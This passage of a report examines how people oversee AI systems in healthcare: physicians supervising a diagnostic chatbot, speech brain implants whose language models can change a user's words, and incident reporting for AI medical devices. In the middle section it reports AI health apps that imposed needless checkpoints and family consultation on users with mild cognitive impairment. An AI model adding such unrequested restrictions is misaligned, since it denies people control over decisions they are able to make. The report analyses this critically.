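The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they made remarks to patients three times. In one case, a supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, a supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The patient could presumably have corrected the error about the operation, but the other two remarks concerned urgency, which patients find harder to judge.

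It is reassuring that the supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the 95% confidence interval still allows for a true stop rate of up to 3.6%. The result also doesn't show how many errors the supervisors would have caught, because nobody planted any. A supervisor who noticed a small mistake could have corrected it after the chat instead of stopping the conversation.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments. Its first suggestion was right for 55, so the other 43 would have been wrong about their diagnosis if they had simply accepted it. The supervisors could not have corrected all of these errors immediately, because some diagnoses became clear only after tests. Each patient's main protection was an appointment with a clinician within days.

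The study also left out many of the people for whom a wrong answer would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or seeking mental health help. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not show whether AMIE would send a real patient to an emergency department when necessary. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have changed how they used the system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

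Having a physician oversee every conversation would be too expensive for most clinics, and it also made AMIE harder to use. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who had only a phone. About 7% of enrolled patients could not finish because of problems with their devices. The clinicians who later saw the patients received the transcript as a further check, but in 16 of 60 completed surveys, they said they had not had a chance to review it before the appointment.

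Brodeur and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. One physician can presumably cover several conversations this way. It works for advice about a mild rash, but a patient with chest pain could act on a wrong reply before the physician reads it.

Brodeur and colleagues write that patients "cannot be assumed to play any oversight role" in future autonomous systems. This is right for diagnosis and urgency, but too broad as a general rule. AMIE itself relies on patients to check its summary of what it has understood and invites corrections before giving an assessment. Patients can do this better than a supervising physician, who first hears about the symptoms during the chat.

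### Checkpoints around people with cognitive impairment

Some patients struggle even with these checks. A person with dementia may not remember what the meter showed, or whether they took this morning's tablet. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 older people with cognitive impairment used conversational AI systems, including medical question-answering tools and health management apps. They interviewed 31 of them. For the other 14, whose condition made an interview impractical, they interviewed a doctor or family member who knew how the person used the systems.

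Many of the systems brought another person into the decision. One told a man not to decide by himself and to show its answer to his daughter, who then told him what to do. Another required a second person to confirm the change by face recognition before a man could move the time of a reminder. Some apps sent abnormal readings straight to a caregiver. In some families, a doctor reviewed the AI's suggestions before the patient acted on them.

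Doctors and other caregivers valued these checkpoints, partly because they made someone accountable, but many people with mild impairment resented them. An app kept telling one man to consult his family about things he felt able to decide. He told the researchers, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman said that the extra steps, restrictions and compulsory involvement of other people had become a heavy mental burden, even for tasks she could once complete alone.

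These complaints show that the checkpoints were a burden, and that some systems imposed them where little was at stake. They do not show that the checkpoints were wrong, because the study did not measure how many faulty outputs they stopped. A wrong insulin dose can kill, while a wrongly timed reminder is usually a nuisance, so a system could require a second person for the dose and leave the reminder to the patient. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that the level of protection should vary with the person's abilities, because safeguards that help someone with severe impairment can needlessly restrict someone with mild impairment.

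A second person also helps only if they know something relevant to the chatbot's answer. A daughter can tell whether her father has already eaten or taken his tablets, so she may catch errors that he no longer can. But she is probably no better than any other lay person at judging whether a diagnosis is right. Asking her to approve a diagnosis would delay the answer and add little protection, so a clinician would need to check it instead.

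Warnings did not always work as intended either. One woman saw a warning to leave an issue to her family and stopped, although she told the researchers that she had not fully understood it. Obeying it may have kept her safe, but she might have obeyed a wrong instruction just as readily.

People with severe impairment appeared to object much less, but Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the systems suited them. These people used the systems less often and for simpler tasks, and caregivers often pressed the buttons for them. Some may have adjusted their expectations, and others may have been unable to recognise or describe a problem. One caregiver said the woman in her care just did as she was told.

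The researchers learned about people with severe impairment only through caregivers, who could describe what these people did but not how they felt about it. A manufacturer that judged its product by complaints would have the same problem, because it would hear most from users who can still recognise and explain a fault, and could mistake the others' silence for satisfaction.

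## People whose speech device says what they did not mean

A patient reading a chatbot's diagnosis usually cannot tell whether it is wrong. Someone who speaks through a speech neuroprosthesis, the brain implant mentioned at the start, knows better than anyone what they meant to say. But they may struggle to tell anyone that the device got it wrong, because people have these implants when they cannot speak intelligibly.

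### From brain activity to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental device that a man known as T15 has used at home for nearly two years. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.

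When T15 tries to speak, the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability that he is attempting each of the 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, of American English. A language model combines the sounds into probable word sequences from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, and each word appears on a screen. After he finishes, a larger language model rescores the candidate sentences and the software displays the highest-scoring one. He can then have a synthetic voice, built to sound like his own before the illness, read it aloud.

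The language model is there because the brain signal is ambiguous, but it can also replace a sentence that the signal got right. Suppose a man wants to pay his electricity bill and tries to say "Bring me my bills". The lips close in the same way for *b* and *p*, so the signal favours "bills" over "pills" by only 0.6 to 0.4. The language model gives the more common request, "Bring me my pills", a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The software multiplies the two figures for each sentence:

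- "bills": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- "pills": 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

"Pills" accounts for 0.36 of the 0.42 total, or about 86%, so the device says "pills". The man wanted his bills, but the device would have said "bills" only if the signal had favoured that word by more than 0.9 to 0.1.

His caregiver hears a fluent, sensible request in a familiar voice, with no sign of an error. Errors in some of T15's published sentences are just as hard for a listener to detect. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, and a listener could not guess which. Other sentences are plainly garbled, such as "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

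Developers could give the language model less weight, but this would not help much here. If they halved its weight, which means taking the square root of its probabilities, "pills" would still come out twice as likely as "bills". "Bills" would come out ahead only if the weight fell below about a fifth, and the device would then get many ordinary sentences wrong. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports a session of Mandarin sentences in which a device got 61.5% of characters right from the brain signal alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. An average gain like this can hide sentences that the model made worse, most likely unusual ones.

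### Accuracy in the laboratory and at home

Accuracy has risen quickly. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) reports a device that decoded a participant's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, but with a large vocabulary, nearly a quarter of the words were wrong. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, describes another participant from that period whose device reached 78 words a minute with 25% of words wrong. It also describes a man with ALS, evidently T15, whose device got 97.5% of words right over more than eight months.

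Trying to move paralysed muscles is tiring, so researchers have also worked on inner speech, in which the user only imagines speaking. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues decoded imagined sentences in real time from three people. All three preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort, but the device made far more mistakes with it.

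| Trial | How the person spoke | Vocabulary | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | Attempted speech | 50 words | 9.1% |
| Willett and colleagues | Attempted speech | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Inner speech | 50 words | 14–33% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Inner speech | 125,000 words | 26–54% |
| Card and colleagues | Attempted speech, with sound | 125,000 words | under 1% |
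| Card and colleagues | Attempted speech, silent | 125,000 words | 3.5% |

These figures come from tests in which the researchers told participants what to say and so knew the right answer. A small error rate per word also adds up over a sentence. If errors were independent, a device that got 99% of words right would get about 90% of ten-word sentences completely right. At 76% accuracy, roughly what Willett and colleagues achieved with the large vocabulary, it would get about 6% completely right.

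At home, T15 chose his own words and judged the results himself. After each sentence he could correct the text, then rated it by looking at a button or moving a cursor with his brain signals. The choices were "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" and "incorrect". The researchers asked him to be strict, so "cat" for "cats" counted as an error.

He produced 183,060 sentences, averaging about 11 words each. The device got 53.3% of them completely right, and he corrected another 12.9%. He left 26.1% as mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so were incorrect. The device did much worse in his own conversations than in the prompted tests. Long sentences, fatigue and changes of topic affected its accuracy, and he often ran several sentences together before stopping.

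T15 corrected only about 28% of the sentences that came out wrong. The share is a little higher if we count only the period after he got the correction feature, more than seven months after his surgery. He had noticed the other errors too, since he rated those sentences as faulty. Presumably he often thought his listener would understand anyway, or that correcting the sentence was not worth the effort. A hospital manager who counted only his corrections would conclude that he had missed most of the faults.

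Nobody knows how many errors T15 missed. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong rating button on fewer than 1% of sentences, but they had no independent record of what he meant to say. To help find out, researchers could change a word on the screen during a prompted test and see whether he still rated the sentence as correct. He might well overlook a plausible substitute in a long sentence, much as people overlook their own typing errors.

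The software retrains the decoder on the sentences he confirms, so he can get a fault fixed unusually quickly, without writing to anyone. But if he confirmed "pills" when he meant "bills", the software would learn to treat that brain activity as a request for pills.

### Ways to object, and how long they take

A speech device can require confirmation, staying silent until the user approves a sentence, or it can offer a veto, speaking unless the user stops it in time. If the user can no longer signal approval or objection, a device that requires confirmation leaves them silent, while one with a veto keeps speaking for them without their control.

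T15's device works much like the first kind, since he sees each sentence before deciding whether to play it. He presses a button by looking at it for between half a second and a second. He produced an average of about 410 sentences on each day of use, so one extra press per sentence would take him three to seven minutes a day. That seems worthwhile for control over what the voice says. Even a short delay could matter in an emergency, and a broken eye tracker could block a call for help, so an alarm that needs no confirmation would be sensible.

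Rejecting a sentence is quicker than replacing it. The times below are estimates for T15, based on the speeds that Card and colleagues report.

| Way to object or correct | Approximate time | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a "reject" button | 0.5–1 second | Eye movement and the eye tracker |
| Move a cursor to a large button with brain signals and click | 3 seconds | The implant and a separate decoder |
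| Say a four-word sentence again | 5 seconds | The implant, the speech decoder and the language model |
| Spell a five-letter word by gaze | 10 seconds | Eye movement and the eye tracker |
| Have an expert caregiver interpret ten spoken words | 90 seconds | Some remaining speech and a caregiver who understands it |

Repeating the sentence may fail several times for the same reason. Suppose each new attempt at "Bring me my bills" gives independent evidence of 0.6 to 0.4 in favor of "bills", and the software combines the attempts. After two attempts, "pills" still leads with 80%. "Bills" takes the lead only at the sixth attempt, after half a minute. This estimate is optimistic because *b* and *p* will look alike in the signal every time, so the attempts are not truly independent. The man would do better to spell the one word by gaze.

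He would do better still if the device showed him the next most likely sentence. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, suggest offering likely alternatives based on the decoder's probabilities. "Bills" was the decoder's second choice, so he could select it with one look. This works only when the intended sentence is on the list. If the decoder has badly misread him, he has to spell out the sentence or start again.

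For people who cannot rely on gaze, Sankaran and colleagues recommend a control signal that the device can detect very reliably, such as an attempt to move a hand. The brain activity for a hand movement is quite different from that for speech, and researchers have decoded both from the same implant. T15 originally clicked by trying to squeeze his right fist. A hand signal is a good safeguard against the language model's mistakes because it bypasses the model. It does not help if the electrodes fail or a cable comes loose, since the speech and hand decoders would then fail together.

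Gaze control also has weaknesses. T15 had to recalibrate the eye tracker if he or the monitor moved, or if the light changed. This took less than 30 seconds, but if the tracker was too inaccurate for him to reach the calibration button, a caregiver had to help with a computer mouse. He selected large buttons faster by gaze than with the brain-controlled cursor, but small ones much more slowly. The size of the "reject" button can therefore affect whether a user manages to object.

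### When the objection goes through the faulty device

Suppose the man who wanted his bills can communicate only through the speech decoder. He sees his caregiver reach for the medicine and tries to say "No, I said bills". The signal for "bills" is still weak and the language model still rates "pills" as more likely, so the device says "No, I said pills". The caregiver, who may have been about to check, hears a confirmation and becomes more certain that he wants the medicine. An insulin pump's alarm fails in a similar way when it relies on the same faulty sensor used to calculate the dose.

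He could try different words, such as "the electricity letter", which the language model may be more likely to get right. Healthy speakers also rephrase when a listener mishears them. But he has to work out why the device failed, and each new sentence can fail too. With the older devices that got a quarter of words wrong, a four-word objection would come out completely right only about a third of the time.

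The difficulty is greater for devices that speak while the user is still trying to talk. The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system by Littlejohn and co-authors that processes brain activity in 80-millisecond pieces and starts speaking about 1.1 seconds after it detects an attempt to speak. The participant reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. At that rate, a ten-word sentence would take nearly 13 seconds, so the listener would hear the beginning long before the user had finished.

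A user of such a device cannot approve each sentence before the device speaks it. Sankaran and colleagues point out that the user may have to add another phrase to correct what the device has already said. People who can speak do the same when they make a slip, and many users would probably accept the risk in return for being able to interrupt, joke and answer promptly. But this works only if the device gets the correction right. A fast device therefore needs a separate way for the user to signal an error, even if it is only a light or a tone that means the listener should wait.

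### Words the user never tried to say

A device can also produce words when its user is only listening, reading or thinking. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) reports that hearing speech can falsely activate a brain–computer interface. However, *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* describes a decoder that had no false activations in 63.2 minutes of attempted speech, reading and listening by two people. False activation therefore seems avoidable, but the test was so short that a true rate of almost three an hour would be consistent with the result at the usual 95% level. T15 used his device for about 9.5 hours a day once he no longer needed a researcher present, so at that rate he would have had up to 27 unwanted outputs a day.

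Kunz and colleagues found that the brain areas that control speech movements encode some thoughts a person does not mean to express, which Sankaran and colleagues had thought highly unlikely in 2023. One participant memorised a row of three arrows, and the researchers could tell better than chance which arrows she had seen, apparently because she was repeating the directions to herself. Two others silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. When participants thought freely, the output was mostly gibberish, so nobody has shown that a device can read out a private train of thought.

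Kunz and colleagues tested two protections. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined sentences as silence, which worked well on recorded data but still needs testing in live use. For inner speech, they set the device to decode only after the user imagined a keyword. It detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy in one participant, which is consistent with one error in 80 trials.

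A confirmation step also helps here, but only with what the device says aloud. T15's screen shows words as the software decodes them, so a visitor may read a sentence before T15 can reject it. Turning the screen away from visitors would be a simple remedy.

### A signal that the brain produces on seeing a mistake

All the methods above require the user to do something, but brain activity might also reveal an error without any deliberate action. In the preprint *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in the speech movement areas fired differently when people using a brain-to-text device saw a mistake in its output. A computer could identify the device's errors from this activity with up to 86% accuracy. The activity also differed depending on whether the displayed word had the wrong sound or the wrong meaning.

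This could help the man who wanted his bills. The signal would arise when he read "pills" on the screen, and the language model could not change it. The signal might also show what kind of mistake the device had made. If it showed that the word sounded almost right but meant something different, that would point towards "bills".

Whether 86% is good enough depends on how often the device is wrong. The figure is a best result, and it does not separate the detection rate from the false alarm rate. A device that gets 99% of words right makes 10 errors in 1,000 words. If the detector catches 86% of wrong words and also flags 14% of correct ones, it would catch 8 or 9 of those errors and raise about 139 false alarms. At T15's usual speed of 56 words a minute, he would get a false alarm about every eight seconds.

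The developer could set a higher threshold for raising an alarm. In signal detection terms, a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 14% correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2. With the same sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 43% of the errors. In the same 1,000 words, it would catch 4 errors and raise 10 false alarms, which a user might tolerate.

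The signal would be more useful for whole sentences in everyday conversation, because more of them are wrong. Nearly 47% of T15's sentences at home contained an error. If the detector flagged 86% of the wrong sentences and 14% of the correct ones, about five in six of its alarms would be correct. As the speech decoder improves, errors become rarer and a larger share of the alarms will be false, so a developer would have to retest the detector after each improvement.

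What the device does after an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Deleting every flagged word would damage many good sentences, whereas pausing the voice and offering alternatives would delay the user by about a second for each false alarm. Pausing would be the safer way to start, since the signal might reflect surprise or a change of mind as well as an error, and the user should decide which.

 

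The signal also has limits that better statistics will not remove. It appears only after the user has seen or heard the mistake, and by then the device may have already spoken the wrong word. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, used brain activity from before an error, but for cursor movement rather than speech. *Insular error network enables self-correcting intracranial brain-computer interface* looked for error signals across a wider network in people with epilepsy, who were also using a device for movement. Neither result shows that a device could catch a wrong word before saying it. If a user overlooks a wrong word, there is presumably no error signal to detect.

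Using the signal may change it. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, explains that the brain compares the feedback it expects with what it gets, so changing the timing or accuracy of that feedback can change the activity the device decodes. A detector trained on a device that never reacts to errors might therefore work less well on one that does. Researchers would need to test the detector in live conversation, over months and in more people, and count both the correct sentences it interrupts and the wrong ones it stops.

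### Who is able to object

T15 knows when a sentence is wrong and can object. He understands the screen, can move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, and has caregivers who can interpret some of his speech. For someone in his position, a confirmation button and a spelling keyboard make oversight quite effective, perhaps more so than for any of the clinicians or patients in the earlier cases. This is because he knows what he meant to say and can object without relying on the language model.

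Other users can tell that a sentence is wrong but have no way to say so except through the device. T17, a participant in the study by Kunz and colleagues, is close to this position. He has ALS, depends on a ventilator and can move only his eyes, which he uses to communicate. If he lost control of them, an implant might be his only way to communicate. The researchers could still distinguish attempted from imagined words in his brain activity, but they tested him on only seven single words, and he was not among the three people whose sentences they decoded in real time. There is therefore least evidence of accuracy for the people who would depend most on these devices.

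Such a user might be able to object only through a separate hand signal or a detected error signal. A caregiver could check the device each day by asking questions with known answers, such as whether today is Sunday or whether the user has a brother. A device answering yes or no at random would get all five of five such questions right only about 3% of the time. The caregiver could then ask "Do you want your pills?" and "Do you want something else?", and treat two yeses as a sign of trouble. These checks are slow, but they give the caregiver some independent evidence.

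Some people cannot reliably tell that a sentence is wrong, for example because a stroke or dementia has damaged their understanding of language. The studies of T15 and others depended on participants who could follow instructions and, in T15's case, judge whole sentences, so their results do not carry over to this group. A confirmation button could make matters worse. The user might press it just because it is there, and the listener would take the sentence as approved. As with cognitively impaired people who use chatbots, a lack of complaints would not show that the device was working.

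A caregiver can help such a user if the sentence is about something the caregiver can check, such as whether the room is cold. They can't check whether the user wants to see a particular friend. A caregiver who approves or rejects sentences they can't check is in effect speaking for the user, and other listeners should know that.

To an observer, a user who knows what went wrong but cannot object may look the same as one who has not understood or one who is content. A clinician should therefore assess comprehension and test whether the user can object before anyone takes the user's silence as acceptance.

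### Whose words they are

Sankaran and colleagues define agency in this setting as the ability to author and send messages that carry out one's intentions. They discuss the philosophers Maslen and Rainey's 2021 concern that language models may make a device more efficient while reducing the user's control. The model adds knowledge from outside the user's brain, and it can shift a message towards what people usually say.

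Sankaran and colleagues agree with the principle but reply that the brain signal alone is very inaccurate, and a language model brings the output closer to what the user meant. They argue that restricting the model would not necessarily give the user more agency as long as it has this effect. They are more cautious about models that complete a sentence before the user has tried to say it, which saves time but may lead the user to settle for a suggestion that is only roughly right.

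The reply is convincing for most sentences. Without the language model, users would have more errors to correct and less energy for conversation. But an average improvement does not resolve the concern about unusual sentences, because the model does the most harm when someone says something unexpected, such as a strange joke, an unfamiliar name or a decision that surprises their family. These may be the sentences where it matters most that the words are the user's own.

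Confirmation helps settle whether a sentence is the user's own. A user who reads and approves a sentence has adopted it, much as people adopt a letter that someone else drafted for them. Clinicians who sign drafted notes show how weak such approval can be, although the user of a speech device at least knows what they meant. Approval can also be partial, as when T15 let many sentences stand as "mostly correct", which is fine for a chat about video games but not for consent to surgery.

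Users should be responsible for what their device says only when they can control it. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is responsible only if they could have made a difference and knew enough to do so. A user whose device insults a visitor before they can stop it meets neither condition, but would meet both if they had read the insult on the screen and played it anyway. A record of whether the user confirmed a sentence could therefore protect both the user and the listener, provided the user can choose when the device keeps records. T15's device, for example, has a privacy mode that saves nothing.

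Sankaran and colleagues want users to set the balance between speed and accuracy themselves, and T15 has in effect done so. Over time he moved from speech with sound to silent speech, which was less accurate for him but less tiring and much faster. A developer who cared only about accuracy might have discouraged him. He can also switch the profanity filter on or off.

Messages should be confirmed more carefully when the stakes are high. Sankaran and colleagues give legal testimony as an example, citing work by Chandler and co-authors, and suggest that users endorse important messages with their most reliable control signal. Medical decisions deserve the same care. A doctor who hears "I want to continue treatment" from the device could show the patient that sentence and its opposite side by side and ask them to choose by gaze or a hand signal, so that the answer doesn't pass through the language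 model.

This would matter even more if the model had adapted to the user. Sankaran and colleagues propose letting users decide how closely it follows the way they have spoken in the past. A close fit would probably reduce errors in everyday talk. But someone who has agreed to treatment for years may one day want to refuse it, and a model trained on their earlier sentences would assign that refusal a low probability.

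## What happens when a user reports a faulty output

When a person rejects a wrong sentence on a speech device, or a doctor corrects an AI-drafted letter, that deals with the one faulty output, but in most cases the device stays the same. It improves only if somebody tells the manufacturer what went wrong, and that report can get lost at several points.

Suppose a hospital uses a generative AI system, regulated as a medical device, to draft discharge letters. A patient takes 10 mg of methotrexate for arthritis once a week, but the draft says once a day, an error that can be fatal. The doctor notices, changes the draft to "once a week" and signs the letter, so this patient is not harmed.

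### From the ward to the manufacturer

After correcting the letter in a few seconds, the doctor has little immediate reason to fill in an incident form, which takes longer. Health professionals told the MHRA, Britain's regulator, that workload contributes significantly to the underreporting of safety incidents in general (*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence*, 2026). The doctor may also regard the correction as ordinary proofreading. In the scribe pilot at Davis, physicians changed about 85% of the notes, too many to report every change. Hospitals would have to say which corrections to report, and some respondents asked the regulator for guidance on this.

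If the doctor does report the error, the report will probably go first to the hospital's incident system, where somebody has to realise that the software was involved. "Wrong methotrexate dose in discharge letter, corrected before sending" looks like a human slip unless the form records who or what wrote the letter.

The manufacturer then needs the original draft, the software version and the records the model received. Without them, it can't tell whether the model misread "weekly", the software loaded an old prescription, or the patient's record was already wrong. But the doctor may have overwritten the draft, and running the case again may not reproduce it, because a generative system can write a different letter the second time.

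Sending this material to the manufacturer creates a privacy problem. Respondents to the British call for evidence worried that the monitoring of devices after sale would give companies inappropriate access to confidential patient data. The hospital can remove the patient's name but not the list of medicines, because the list is the evidence. It would help if the product kept original drafts inside the hospital for a limited time, so that staff could send a redacted copy with the report.

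### Who must tell the regulator

In the United States, the European Union and Great Britain, the main duty to report falls on the manufacturer.

| | Manufacturer must report | Hospital must report under device law | Who else may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | Deaths and serious injuries | Clinicians and patients, through FDA's MedWatch programme |
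| European Union | Serious incidents, including some that harmed nobody | Nothing under the Medical Device Regulation, though national law can require it | Clinicians, users and patients, through national authorities |
| Great Britain | Serious incidents, defined much as in the EU | Nothing | Clinicians and the public, through MHRA's Yellow Card scheme |

In the United States, manufacturers usually have 30 days to report. In the European Union, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation gives them 15 days, or less if there is a death or a serious threat to public health. American hospitals also have a duty to report, but it doesn't extend to physicians' offices, so a family doctor there can choose whether to report a fault.

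The methotrexate error hurt nobody, but the manufacturer might still have to report it in all three places. In the United States, manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, and the European definition of a serious incident includes one that "might have led" to serious harm. But a manufacturer can report only what it hears about, and American hospitals do not have to pass on a malfunction that injured no one. The AI Act's requirement that European hospitals report risks will not apply to medical devices before August 2028. When a doctor corrects a fault before it harms anyone, the regulator therefore usually learns of it only if the doctor or hospital chooses to report it.

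The word "malfunction" is also easier to apply to a pump than to a language model. American rules define it as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A manufacturer that has declared an error in 2% of drafts could argue that one wrong letter is within specification. The argument is weak, because a device that recommends a fatal dose is not performing as intended, but it gives the company some room to file the case as an expected error. European law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, but they need users to keep reporting errors in order to detect an increase.

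These duties apply only to software that counts as a device. They do not cover an American program that meets the four criteria for exemption, or a British scribe that only summarises conversations. Mills & Reeve report that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has opened an investigation into voice-based scribes in hospitals, partly because the arrangements for reporting incidents involving them are still poorly understood.

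### From a report to a correction

A regulator can detect patterns that no single hospital can. Three hospitals may each report one wrong methotrexate dose and regard it as a freak event, but the regulator can connect the reports if it recognises that they involve the same product.

The manufacturer still has to find a remedy. It could add an ordinary software rule that holds any letter containing daily methotrexate until a clinician confirms the dose. That would work quickly, but only for this drug. Retraining the model might prevent similar errors with other weekly medicines, but it could also change letters it previously got right, so the manufacturer would have to test the product again. If the underlying model belongs to another company, the manufacturer may not be able to retrain it.

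Regulators are trying to shorten this stage. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree certain kinds of change with the regulator in advance, then make them without seeking new approval each time. FDA already accepts such plans. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says MHRA has committed to publishing draft guidance on them by December 2026 and plans guidance on documenting a device's dependence on general-purpose models. A plan would speed up corrections the manufacturer had foreseen, but an unexpected fault might still need a full review.

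### What American device reports record

American reports are the easiest to study because FDA has published them in a searchable database called MAUDE. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events reported between 2015 and October 2021 that involved devices using machine learning.

Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. The researchers classified 93% of the events as problems with the device and 7% as problems with how somebody used it, but the use problems were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient. That comparison is based on only roughly 19 reports of use problems. The difference may also be partly due to people having little reason to report their own mistakes unless someone was hurt.

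Only about 4% of the events, or some 11 reports in nearly seven years, were near misses, where oversight worked because somebody intervened in time. Users of all these devices are unlikely to have prevented harm that rarely, so most successful interventions probably never reached the database.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked a larger set of 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. That averages little more than one report per device, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, notably a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter. Users of both products can get independent evidence that a result is wrong, because a laboratory can retest a sample and a patient can prick another finger. This may help explain why they reported so much, although heavy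 use and diligent reporting by manufacturers could also produce this pattern.

Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting categories do not fit some of the ways AI fails. A report classifies an event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else, and describes what happened on one occasion. Some faults exist only across many occasions:

- Under concept drift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes, for example because a new treatment alters which patients recover.
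- Under covariate shift, the patients differ from those in the training data, perhaps because a hospital starts serving an older population.
- An unstable algorithm gives very different answers to nearly identical patients.

Some faults are not visible to any single user. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, two people received opposite advice about the same symptoms, but neither could have reported the contradiction because each saw only their own advice. Clinicians using the weak sepsis model had no single event to report.

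Errors from generative systems are also hard to describe using fixed categories. A category such as "incorrect result" could cover an invented symptom, a missing allergy and a wrong dose, which have different causes and need different remedies. Users can explain the specific error in the report's free text, but only if they still have the system's draft.

### Few reports and many errors

A manufacturer can expect *R* = *F* × *d* × *r* reports, where *F* is the number of faulty outputs, *d* is the detection rate and *r* is the share of detected faults that users report. *R* can be small because any of the three is small.

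Suppose an old version of a drafting tool produces 100 faulty letters a month, many of them visibly garbled. Doctors notice 80 and report one in ten of those, so the manufacturer receives 8 reports. A new version produces 200 faulty letters a month, but it writes more fluently, so doctors notice only 40. If they again report one in ten, the manufacturer receives 4 reports. Reports have halved, even though the number of unnoticed faulty letters has risen from 20 to 160.

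The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real risk with generative systems, because an update can easily make errors harder to see. Most of the primary care doctors in Biro's simulation trusted the drafts, so the group would have given a manufacturer little warning.

Under this formula, better oversight can also make a device look worse. A hospital that raises *d* from 20% to 60% by training its doctors will send three times as many reports about an unchanged product. A manager who uses the number of reports to measure failure may then conclude that the training or the device has failed.

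To estimate *F* from reports, a manufacturer would need to know *d* and *r*. Planted errors can give an estimate of *d*. To estimate *r*, the hospital could sample drafts, identify the corrections that removed a clinical error, and count how many led to a report. Without these estimates, reports are still valuable as warnings about particular faults but nearly useless for measuring how often a device is wrong. One possible solution is automatic monitoring, which doesn't depend on user reports.

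### Britain's Yellow Card and the National Commission

Britain's MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group, in September 2025. A call for evidence received 761 responses between December and February. Between 61% and 68% of respondents in every group MHRA analysed disagreed that the current framework for monitoring devices after sale is sufficient.

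Yellow Card already accepts reports about medical devices, including those that use AI, but the responses suggested that some health professionals do not know this. One respondent asked for a central system that "mirrors" Yellow Card and would accept reports of hallucinations, misdiagnoses and wrong treatment recommendations. Others wanted a national system for AI incidents that could find patterns across hospitals. MHRA doesn't say what share of professionals were unaware, and the respondents chose to take part, so the responses can't show how widespread this lack of awareness is.

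A separate system for reporting AI incidents could include better questions, such as whether the software invented or omitted information. But the doctor would first have to know that AI had caused the fault. If the methotrexate error came from a wrong entry in the patient's record, a report to that system would go to the wrong place. Adding the questions to Yellow Card seems simpler, because the doctor could report the wrong dose without knowing what caused it.

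The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information throughout a product's life, and for better awareness of how to report (numbering from Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also lists recommendations to improve Yellow Card and set up processes for manufacturers to report emerging risks and declining performance. Manufacturers' reports could reveal a drifting model even if no clinician had noticed an error.

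According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the public should be able to search easily for safety information about a specific AI device, including adverse incidents, and MHRA should make its safety information clear and suited to the public's needs. The Commission also set out a "proportionate approach" to telling patients when AI is used in their care. It recommended that the health department bring health organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

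Telling patients when AI is used in their care could matter for reporting as well as trust. A patient who finds the wrong dose in a discharge letter will probably assume the doctor made a mistake. They can complain about the doctor, but they have no reason to mention a device they have never heard of, so the manufacturer may not learn of the error.

The public search tool is more likely to be misunderstood. A patient who compares two products may choose the one with fewer reported incidents, but that product could have fewer users, or users who notice fewer of its errors. The tool would be more informative if it showed how many people use each device and, where anyone has measured it, how often users detect its errors.

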